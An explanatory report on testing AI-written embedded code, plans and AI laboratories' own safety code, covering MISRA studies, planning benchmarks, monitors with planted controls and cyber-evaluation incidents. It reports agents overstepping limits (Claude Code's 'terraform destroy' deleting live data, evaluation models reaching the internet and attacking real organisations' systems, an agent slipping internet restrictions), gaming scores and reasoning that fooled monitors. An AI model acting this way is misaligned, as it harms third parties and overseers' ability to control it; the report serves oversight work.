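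Under DO-178C, teams derive tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests don't reach. Any gap means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code nobody asked for. An AI agent can easily hide these gaps by reading the code and adding tests until coverage reaches 100%. The report to the regulator would then look complete, even though tests written from the code tend to share its mistakes.

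### Experiments with generated embedded code

Embedded code runs on a controller inside a device, and much of it has to follow a coding standard. The best-known standards are MISRA C and MISRA C++, which restrict the two languages to safer subsets. Umer (2025) notes in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* that DO-178C requires a team to define and follow such a standard. Umer had five models write checksum programs in C++. None fully complied with MISRA C++ at the first attempt, and violations ranged from 13 for DeepSeek to 67 for Meta AI.

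In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) tested whether code from six assistants complied with MISRA C and whether it worked. Each assistant wrote each of two programs three times. The first calculates a CRC, a checksum that reveals damaged data. The second is an encoder for COBS, a method that removes all zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark where the message ends. For example, the bytes 45 00 3C become 02 45 02 3C, where each 02 is the distance in bytes to where the next zero was, or to the end of the message. Öztop required full compliance with MISRA C in every prompt.

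| Assistant | CRC: violations per run | CRC: worked first time | COBS: violations per run | COBS: worked first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude | 2.3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

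On the COBS task, Claude's code had the fewest violations and failed most often. Öztop suggests that Claude may have followed the coding rules at the expense of the program's logic. Two failed runs are weak evidence for this, and the CRC task didn't show the same pattern: Claude had the most violations there, and all its programs worked. In both failed runs the encoder added extra zeros. Many COBS programs add a zero on purpose to mark the end of the message, so the wording of the task may have contributed. Which model Öztop tested is also unclear, because the report calls it "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", and no model of that name existed in December 2025.

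The experiment does show that a count of violations is a poor measure of safety. About half of the violations on the COBS task (68 of 132) were against one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit. This line breaks it:

```c
if (length > capacity) return 0;
```

The line stops the program from writing past the end of its storage, so the code is safer with it than with no check. Three other violations involved calculations that could produce an invalid memory address, and each deserves more attention than all 68 early exits. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote a decoder that nobody had requested, which added more code that could violate the rules. Under DO-178C, the team would have to remove the decoder or justify it with a requirement.

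*Generation and Verification* (2026) makes a more realistic comparison, scoring an automotive assistant on 822 C and C++ functions against production code written before the assistant was introduced. The study does not reward code for resembling the human version, because similarity is weak evidence that code meets a standard. But its automatic rule checks only search the code's text for patterns, and it recommends established automotive tools for production use.

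#### Protections that nobody asked for

*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated code meets security requirements that the model wasn't given. It has 924 tasks in firmware C (code that runs directly on a device) and Verilog (a language for designing chips), and models were given only the functional requirements for each. In one example, a setting should lock after it is written once. The generated design passed its ordinary read and write tests, but a second route to the same setting ignored the lock.

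Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model at the first attempt, met 93.9% of the functional requirements and 42.5% of the security requirements. With up to five rounds of feedback on functional faults, these figures rose to 97.7% and 46.1%, so fixing those faults hardly improved security. Even a general reminder about security brought notable gains, which suggests that the models could have included many of the protections they left out. The ranking may be biased, because the same Gemini model generated the tasks, the reference solutions and the tests.

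A safety team should work out the hazards first and turn each protection into a written requirement with its own test, rather than rely on a reminder. These tests work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code, as do the proof tools that Amilon and colleagues used on truck software.

### From a simulation to the road

Chen and colleagues ran the generated chip designs in a simulator and compiled the C code with an ordinary compiler, and Öztop worked on a desktop computer. This is a sensible place to start, but teams test in stages because some faults appear only on the real controller and others only in the real world.

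In a simulation, the code runs on a normal computer and controls a simulated machine. Suppose an AI assistant writes the software for an incubator. The software correctly turns the heater on below 37 °C and off above it, and every unit test passes. But the sensor reports only once a minute, and the heater warms the air by 1 °C every 20 seconds. The simulated temperature rises as much as 3 °C too high before the software turns the heater off.

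In the next stage, the code runs on the target processor, the chip that will be in the product. On a desktop computer, a C `int` usually has 32 bits. On many small controllers it has 16 and can't exceed 32,767. If the code multiplies 300 by 200, the desktop gives 60,000 and the controller typically gives −5,536. The controller is also much slower, so a calculation that takes 1 millisecond on the desktop may miss a 10-millisecond deadline there.

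#### Hardware-in-the-loop testing

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real controller to a simulated physical system that feeds it signals in real time. A car's brake controller, for instance, receives electrical pulses like those turning wheels would produce, and the simulator calculates how the car responds to the controller's commands. Engineers can cut a sensor wire or simulate driving on ice at 130 km/h without endangering anyone.

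This stage can reveal faults that depend on exact timing. Suppose a controller counts pulses from a wheel:

```c
volatile uint16_t pulses;     // an interrupt adds 1 for each pulse
uint16_t now = pulses;        // the main program reads the count
```

An interrupt makes the processor stop what it is doing, run a short piece of code and then carry on. The pulse count is a 16-bit number, but an 8-bit processor reads it one byte at a time. Suppose the count is 255, stored as the bytes 00 and FF. The main program reads the low byte, FF. A pulse then arrives, and the interrupt raises the count to 256, or 01 00. When the program reads the high byte, it gets 01 and combines the two bytes into 01 FF, which is 511. If the last reading was 245, the program calculates 266 new pulses instead of 10, and a speed more than 26 times too high.

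This happens rarely. Assume 1,000 pulses a second, 100 readings a second, and a gap of 0.125 microseconds between the two steps. The low byte goes from FF to 00 once in every 256 pulses, so the expected number of wrong readings per second is

1,000 / 256 × 100 × 0.000000125 ≈ 0.000049,

or about one in 5.7 hours. A desktop computer reads the whole number in one step, so no test there will ever show the fault. Coverage won't help either, because the reading contains no decision and any test runs the whole line. A hardware-in-the-loop simulator can send pulses for a week and compare the controller's speed with the true one, which should expose the fault about 30 times. The usual repair is to block interrupts for the moment it takes to read both bytes.

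#### Field trials

A simulator contains only the situations its builders thought of. Suppose a car brakes automatically when its sensors detect an obstacle while reversing. It passes every simulated test with walls, posts and pedestrians. In a field trial, one driver mounts a bicycle rack on the back, the sensors detect the rack as an obstacle, and the car won't reverse out of the garage. The code meets its specification, so the specification has to change. A medical pump needs a similar trial with real nurses, who may silence an alarm in a way the designers didn't expect.

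Field trials are slow, and a few months without problems reveal little about very rare faults. They also come last, so any repair affects code that has already passed every earlier stage. For aircraft, the FAA expects an analysis of what each change affects and which checks the team must repeat. An assistant can write the exception for bicycle racks in a minute, but the team then has to find out whether the car still brakes for a child standing behind the rack.

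## How can a plan written by an AI be tested before anyone relies on it?

People also ask assistants for plans, such as how to structure a new program, move a database, run an experiment or recover from a crash. A plan may rest on a false assumption, leave out a step, put steps in the wrong order, or include an irreversible step. A compiler catches some errors in code, but a plan is ordinary prose, and no tool automatically rejects a bad one.

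*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes a sensible plan that went wrong in February 2026. He wanted to move a small website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in stages, and to switch visitors over only when everything worked. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases and keeps a list of them in a state file. He had left this file on his old computer but assumed Terraform could read it. Terraform therefore treated his existing systems as missing and began to create them again.

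Grigorev stopped it, told Claude Code to delete the duplicates, and copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked that file, which replaced the list of duplicates with a list of live systems. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list. The command deleted another of his projects, a course platform with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. AWS restored the data 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

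The agent had explained that Terraform should remove whatever Terraform had created, and Grigorev found this logical. But Terraform can print what a destroy command would delete without deleting anything, and that list would have included the live database.

### What planning benchmarks measure

A program can check some plans. Researchers describe a small world in a formal language, listing the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. For example, a truck can drive to London only from a city that has a road to London. The program follows the plan step by step and rejects it if an action is impossible at that point or if the plan doesn't reach the goal.

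*PlanBench* (2022) used problems of this kind, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, to test language models. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Models did worse when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to conventional planning software. Asking a model to criticise its own answers didn't help, and on one type of puzzle it made the results worse because the model failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that models should propose plans and external checkers should judge them, returning objections to the model until a plan passes.

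The claim that language models can't plan no longer holds for newer models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard block problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder tasks, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, 205 for GPT-5 and none for GPT-3.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. Results still vary between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench tests without help, while GPT-5.4 did much worse unless it worked through a formal planning system.

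The advice to use external checkers has held up better. Corrêa and colleagues counted a plan only if a separate validation program accepted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user without a validator might not have known which ones.

These benchmarks also give the model a complete and correct description of its world, which few real projects have. A validator whose description of the state file contained the same mistake would have approved Grigorev's `terraform destroy`.

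Agents do much worse when they have to find out for themselves what a plan affects. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 design proposals that people had written for large software systems. The proposals averaged 5,000 words and the systems 2.4 million lines of code. The agents had to work out which parts to change and then change them. The best ones, built on Claude Opus 5, fully succeeded on 14 tasks. A major cause of failure was that agents missed places that needed changes. When three of the agents were given a list of files and interfaces from the real solution, their success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, but even then none succeeded on more than 34% of tasks.

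### Ideas that did worse in practice

Even experts have trouble judging a plan on paper. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned research ideas to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying them out. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Reviewers who didn't know the source scored the written ideas and, later, the finished projects from 1 to 10:

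| | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw results noticed missing comparisons and how much computing the methods needed. The model is old and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. But reviewers of any plan face the same difficulty, because the results don't exist yet.

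*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on whole projects. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing rented machines that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

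The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5. The other was supposed to design a method for detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. It gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such method could exist. The author who graded that paper called this "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

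Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, although that agent did find realistic data.

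These agents did test their plans, but the tests were too small to justify dropping an idea. Suppose an existing method solves 50% of tasks and a new one would solve 60%. If an agent tries the new method on 20 tasks and drops it for solving 10 or fewer, it will drop the better method about 24% of the time. A new method that also solves only 50% would pass the same test about 41% of the time. With 500 tasks and a cut-off of 275, each error would happen less than 2% of the time.

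### Making a plan testable

To test a plan, someone first has to write down what must be true for it to work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that the plan files coding agents leave in open-source projects mostly list steps, files and tests, and that none clarified requirements or explored different designs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which the agent lists everything the specification omits or leaves ambiguous before any coding starts. The agent suggests an answer for each point, and a person decides. Somebody who knows the job should also add to the list, because the agent can't list a convention it doesn't know.

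It pays to start with assumptions that are doubtful and cheap to test. Suppose assumption A is false with probability p_A and costs c_A to test, and B is false with probability p_B and costs c_B. If either is false, the team has to rewrite the plan. Testing A first costs on average

c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B,

because B needs a test only if A holds. Comparing this with the cost of testing B first shows that A should come first if p_A / c_A is larger than p_B / c_B. For example, a 5-minute database query with a 20% chance of finding a fault should come before a 3-hour trial with a 30% chance. That order takes 149 minutes on average, and the reverse takes 183.5.

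The team should also decide in advance what result would refute each assumption, because people easily talk themselves into accepting a disappointing number. For a software design, the trial can be a rough program that does only the doubtful part. If a design needs a database to answer 2,000 requests a second, a short script can send requests at that rate before anyone builds the rest.

### Rehearsing a database migration

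Suppose a blood donation service wants to move 40 million rows of records to a new database. It closes at 22:00 on Saturday and reopens at 06:00 on Sunday. An assistant writes this plan:

1. Copy all the rows to the new database (2 hours).
2. Delete the old database to free disk space.
3. Connect the booking and laboratory programs to the new database and check them (1 hour).
4. If anything is wrong, restore the old database from last night's backup (30 minutes).

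This seems to leave hours to spare. The team lists the assumptions and tests them:

| Assumption | Test | What would refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two donors share a number | Search for duplicates (1 minute) | Any duplicate | 312 pairs |
| Copying takes at most 2 hours | Copy a random 1% of the rows | More than 72 seconds | 60 seconds |
| The backup restores in 30 minutes | Restore it on a spare machine | More than 1 hour | 4 hours 30 minutes |
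| Only two programs use the old database | Log all connections for a week | A third program | The printer for blood bag labels |

The duplicates are the most dangerous fault. The copying script would overwrite one donor in each pair with the other, so 312 people could end up with somebody else's blood group. The 1% copy would probably have missed this, because it had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both rows of any given pair, and so about a 3% chance of catching any of the 312 pairs.

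A 30-minute restore could be ruled out before the trial, because the backup is 600 GB and the network carries at most 125 MB per second, so the transfer alone needs at least 80 minutes. In the trial the network carried 50 MB per second, and the transfer took 3 hours 20 minutes. Rebuilding the indexes (lookup tables that speed up searches) and checking the restored records took another 70 minutes. The backup was also made at 02:00 on Saturday, and restoring it would lose 20 hours of donations, so the team adds a new backup at 22:00, which takes 45 minutes.

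The team then corrects the plan and rehearses the whole night on a full copy of the database. Copying takes 5 hours 10 minutes, although the 1% trial suggested 100 minutes. The new database updates its indexes after every row, which becomes slow once the indexes no longer fit in memory. Building the indexes after the copy cuts the total to 2 hours 30 minutes. The row counts also differ because the new database rejects 18,400 donations dated 0000-00-00, which the old system used for unknown dates. The copying script skipped these rows without stopping.

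Comparing row counts doesn't reveal a missing column. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) warns that an agent moving data may forget some columns of a wide table, or leave out a whole table it considers obsolete. It uses a script that looks for the likely destination of each old column and flags every value without a match. Some flagged values have only changed format, so a reviewer sets those aside and concentrates on the real losses. Here, such a script finds a column that is empty for almost everyone but records the latex allergies of 2,900 donors.

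#### Putting the deletion last

The measured times also show that the plan deletes the old database too early. The team won't know whether the new system works until 02:15, after the backup, the copy and an hour of checks, but a restore would have to start by 01:30 to finish before the service reopens. The team therefore buys another disk and leaves the old database untouched for two weeks before deleting it. Going back now only requires reconnecting three programs, which took 12 minutes in the rehearsal, so the team can decide as late as 05:45. Once the service reopens, new donations exist only in the new database, so the plan needs a tested way to copy them back to the old one.

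The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open models on thousands of database tasks. Of the 392 trials with permanent losses, 215 lost only a backup copy stored beside the original. One task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. Kaya and colleagues also review three real cases, including the Replit and DataTalks.Club losses, and in each the data came back from a copy the agent could not reach.

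Backups that nobody has tried to restore can fail when people need them. In January 2017, someone at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database. The company then found that none of its five backup methods worked properly. It permanently lost more than six hours of changes, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). GitLab now tests restoring its databases every day and measures recovery times in exercises. Grigorev had never fully tested his restore process either. He now runs an automatic test every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.

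### Do the trials cost more than the plan saves?

Testing a plan often costs more than the AI assistant saved by writing it. Suppose the tests and the rehearsal take two engineers three days each, or 48 hours at $100 an hour, plus $200 for a spare machine. That is $5,000, while the assistant saved perhaps two days of planning, worth $1,600. But if a failed migration would cost the service $100,000, the testing is worth its price as long as it reduces the chance of failure by more than 5 percentage points. A plan written by a person would need most of the same testing.

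The search for duplicates took a minute and found the worst fault. A team can also do less testing when less is at stake. If a plan is easy to undo, such as rearranging the files of a program with a saved earlier version, the easiest way to test it is to carry it out. The objection is strongest for plans that nobody can rehearse in full, such as recovering from a fire in a data centre. Even then, the team can time how long it takes to restore the data and check that the spare equipment starts.

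Agents can further reduce the work of testing by writing the queries and running the rehearsal on a copy. A person should still decide how large each trial has to be, because both agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dropped their best ideas after small tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

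## How can AI laboratories know that their own safety code works?

AI laboratories run some code that can fail without any symptom, unlike a faulty database migration, which somebody usually notices soon after the service reopens. For example, a monitor that scans AI agents' actions may raise no alarms because the agents behaved well or because the monitor is broken.

Here is part of an invented monitor:

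```python
def is_dangerous(record):
    try:
        return danger_score(record) > 0.8
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The function `danger_score` sends the record to a language model, which returns a number from 0 to 1. If that call fails for any reason, the last two lines treat the record as safe. A programmer or an assistant might sensibly add those lines to keep one damaged record from stopping a scan of thousands. But if the laboratory later retires that language model, every call fails, and the monitor reports that every record is safe.

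A laboratory can test its monitor by planting cases that it knows are bad. Suppose it starts with 9,800 ordinary records and adds 200 of agents deleting files they should not have touched. A working monitor flags 130 of the 200 and nothing else, so its detection rate is 65%. A broken monitor flags none. Without the planted cases, both would have produced an empty list.

The detection rate also shows how much an empty list is worth. If the ordinary records contained three bad ones, and the monitor misses each independently 35% of the time, it would miss all three with a probability of

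0.35³ ≈ 4%.

An empty list from this monitor is therefore fairly good evidence that there were fewer than three bad records. The broken monitor would return an empty list even if there were 3,000. The 65% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 72%. It applies only to bad records like the planted ones, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect an agent that leaks passwords.

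The planted records also have to take the same route as the real ones. Suppose another program discards very long records before they reach the monitor. Engineers who give the 200 cases directly to the monitor will still measure 65%, even though the monitor never receives the longest records in real use. The test should also include the people who read the alarms. If they dismiss 40 of the 130 alarms as false, the laboratory acts on only 90 of the 200 bad cases, or 45%.

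### Positive and negative controls

Scientists call a planted bad case a positive control because the test should detect it. A laboratory also needs negative controls, which are cases where the test should find nothing, because a monitor that flags every record would catch all 200 planted cases.

Evaluations need controls too. Suppose a script measures how often a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. An engineer can replace the model with a program that always refuses, and then with one that always gives a prewritten harmful answer. The script should report refusal rates of 100% and 0%. If a third program returns nothing, the script should count errors, not refusals.

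A more realistic control is a real model with a known problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments. Each environment consisted of a task and a program that scored the model's attempts, and the flaws let the model get a high score by cheating. In simulated scenarios, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. If all of them had behaved well, Anthropic could not have told whether the models were safe or the scenarios were too weak to reveal a problem.

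### Three faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude's answers got worse between August and early September 2025. The company found three faults in the software that runs Claude for customers. The company doesn't attribute any of them to AI-written code.

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributes requests made the problem worse, and at the peak 16% of requests in an hour went to the wrong servers. The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

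The third was a compiler bug that an earlier workaround had been hiding. To choose each token, the servers first found the most likely ones using a fast approximate method. Under certain conditions, this method returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to prevent this one as well. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which helped to show where the fault was.

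Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried them on small groups first. It concludes that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A calculation with assumed success rates shows how noise can hide such a fault. Suppose the wrong server reduces the chance of a good answer from 80% to 60%. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average falls by

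0.8% × 20 = 0.16 percentage points.

A benchmark with 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points at this level, so nobody would notice the drop. Even at 16%, the drop would be 3.2 points, which is less than two standard errors. Counting the short requests that arrive at long-request servers would be a far more sensitive test, because there should be none.

Users began complaining about worse answers in early August, before Anthropic had found any of the faults. Their complaints are independent evidence of the decline, but the explanation for it comes only from Anthropic. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and it planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

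These faults affected the quality of answers, and Anthropic doesn't report any harm to safety. But a faulty server, like a broken benchmark, could make a dangerous model look harmless.

### A sealed test with an open connection

Laboratories measure how well a model can attack computers by having it search for a hidden piece of text in a simulated network, which should normally have no internet connection. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had reached the internet and gained access to three organisations' real systems.

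The prompt told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Neither company knew this until the review. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January, so at least one environment had been open about six months before anyone realised.

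Nobody had confirmed that the setup matched its description. One simple check is to request a public web page from inside the test environment and make sure it fails. The same request should succeed from an ordinary computer, because otherwise it may have failed only because the address was mistyped. Together, these results show that one route is closed, but others may be open. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the commentator thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

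Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The testers should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to escape the company's research systems.

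Testers should also check that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task may start looking for solutions elsewhere. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. According to Anthropic, the model then tried to abort the task, but a wrong setting in the evaluation software stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. Testing the command once in a trial run would probably have exposed the fault.

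### Searching for incidents the first search missed

The July review did not include the January incident because the AI agent that Anthropic used to search for relevant runs overlooked a set that also had internet access. The company noticed in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Planting bad cases among the 141,006 runs in the review would not have revealed the gap, since the missing runs were not among them. Finding it required comparing the runs that the agent selected with a complete list.

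Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents, which served as positive controls, but no others of similar or greater severity. Four is a small number of controls, though. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

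Anthropic also tested its monitors on the incidents. It reports that its new real-time monitors, which can block an action, catch this behaviour reliably. Other new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the run, missed the incident that worried the company most. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. A monitor's detection rate on careless agents therefore doesn't show how well it will work when an agent's reasoning contains a convincing excuse.

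Anthropic had relied too much on that reasoning. In July it wrote that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. By then it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

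OpenAI has also tested a monitor on known failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. The test is sensible but easy, because OpenAI had used the same failures to develop the safeguards. A harder test would use failures that the monitor's developers had never seen.

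OpenAI and Anthropic had both concentrated on the places they thought were most dangerous. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs. Anthropic had strengthened its security in the spring, but says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A monitor that works perfectly can still miss an incident in a system it isn't connected to.

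### Reviewing training code and AI-written changes

Some faults don't show up in a model's scores. Anthropic tries not to train models on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer, because this could teach them to hide their real reasoning. In 2026 it found that a fraction of its training runs had trained on the chain of thought by accident. It traced the error to several wrong settings and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. A training run with this kind of error doesn't crash, and the model may still get better at its tasks, but the monitors that read its reasoning become less reliable.

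In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them. During this time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. Automated monitors had found some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

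Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic says it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before merging them, and that it puts its most autonomous coding agents in sandboxes or has classifiers check their actions. The August post gives no detection rate for the reviews, so it's hard to judge how much protection they provide.

A laboratory could plant faults to measure how often its reviewing model catches them. It could take 50 faults from its past incidents, such as a setting that opens a sandbox to the internet, and put each one into a copy of the code as an ordinary-looking change. It would mix these with 50 correct changes and count how many of each the model rejects. The planted changes must never reach the live system, and the model shouldn't have access to the original incident reports.

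### AI agents that do safety research

Laboratories also use agents to run whole safety experiments, including writing the code. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this with agents running Claude Opus 4.8, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The paper covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain a small open-weight model, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and used the scores to choose their next attempt.

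Between three and five benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of three gaps therefore gets zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%.

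#### How the researchers checked the results

The agents could not grade their own work, because they had to submit the trained model to a separate evaluator and never had access to the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them altogether, and the operating system blocked access to its data. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. An agent that changed its code after approval had to get approval again.

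For all ten behaviours, the leading method improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. An AI auditor also used a tool called Petri to invent conversations that might provoke the bad behaviour, and the retrained models nearly always did better than the originals. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely fitted their methods to the benchmarks. However, the auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a judge from another company would make the evidence more independent.

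The researchers also used a monitor to search the agents' records for cheating, and it found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the reported results came from these 39 attempts. The monitor may have missed some cases. If it caught 65% of the cheating, there were about 60 in total. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

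#### A check that could miss a large loss

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced its scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A method failed only if the new score's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the old one's. The test of following instructions had 200 prompts. At a score of 70%, the margin of error is about

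1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 6 percentage points.

The new score has a similar margin, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. With the reported method, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and each drop passed the check. Falls in all ten cases are unlikely to be chance, although some cases share a starting model and so aren't fully independent. Using more prompts, or directly comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts, would make the check more sensitive.

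#### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's shorter account includes a chart in which the agents close 85% of the gap on deception and the human ideas close 20% on average. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

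In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score in this trial, so Petri was not an independent test, although it had been in the main study. Anthropic has published the software for running the agents, and outsiders can repeat the experiments on open-weight models. To repeat the Opus 4.8 trial, they would need Anthropic to give them access to the early version.

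### Safety cases before training continues

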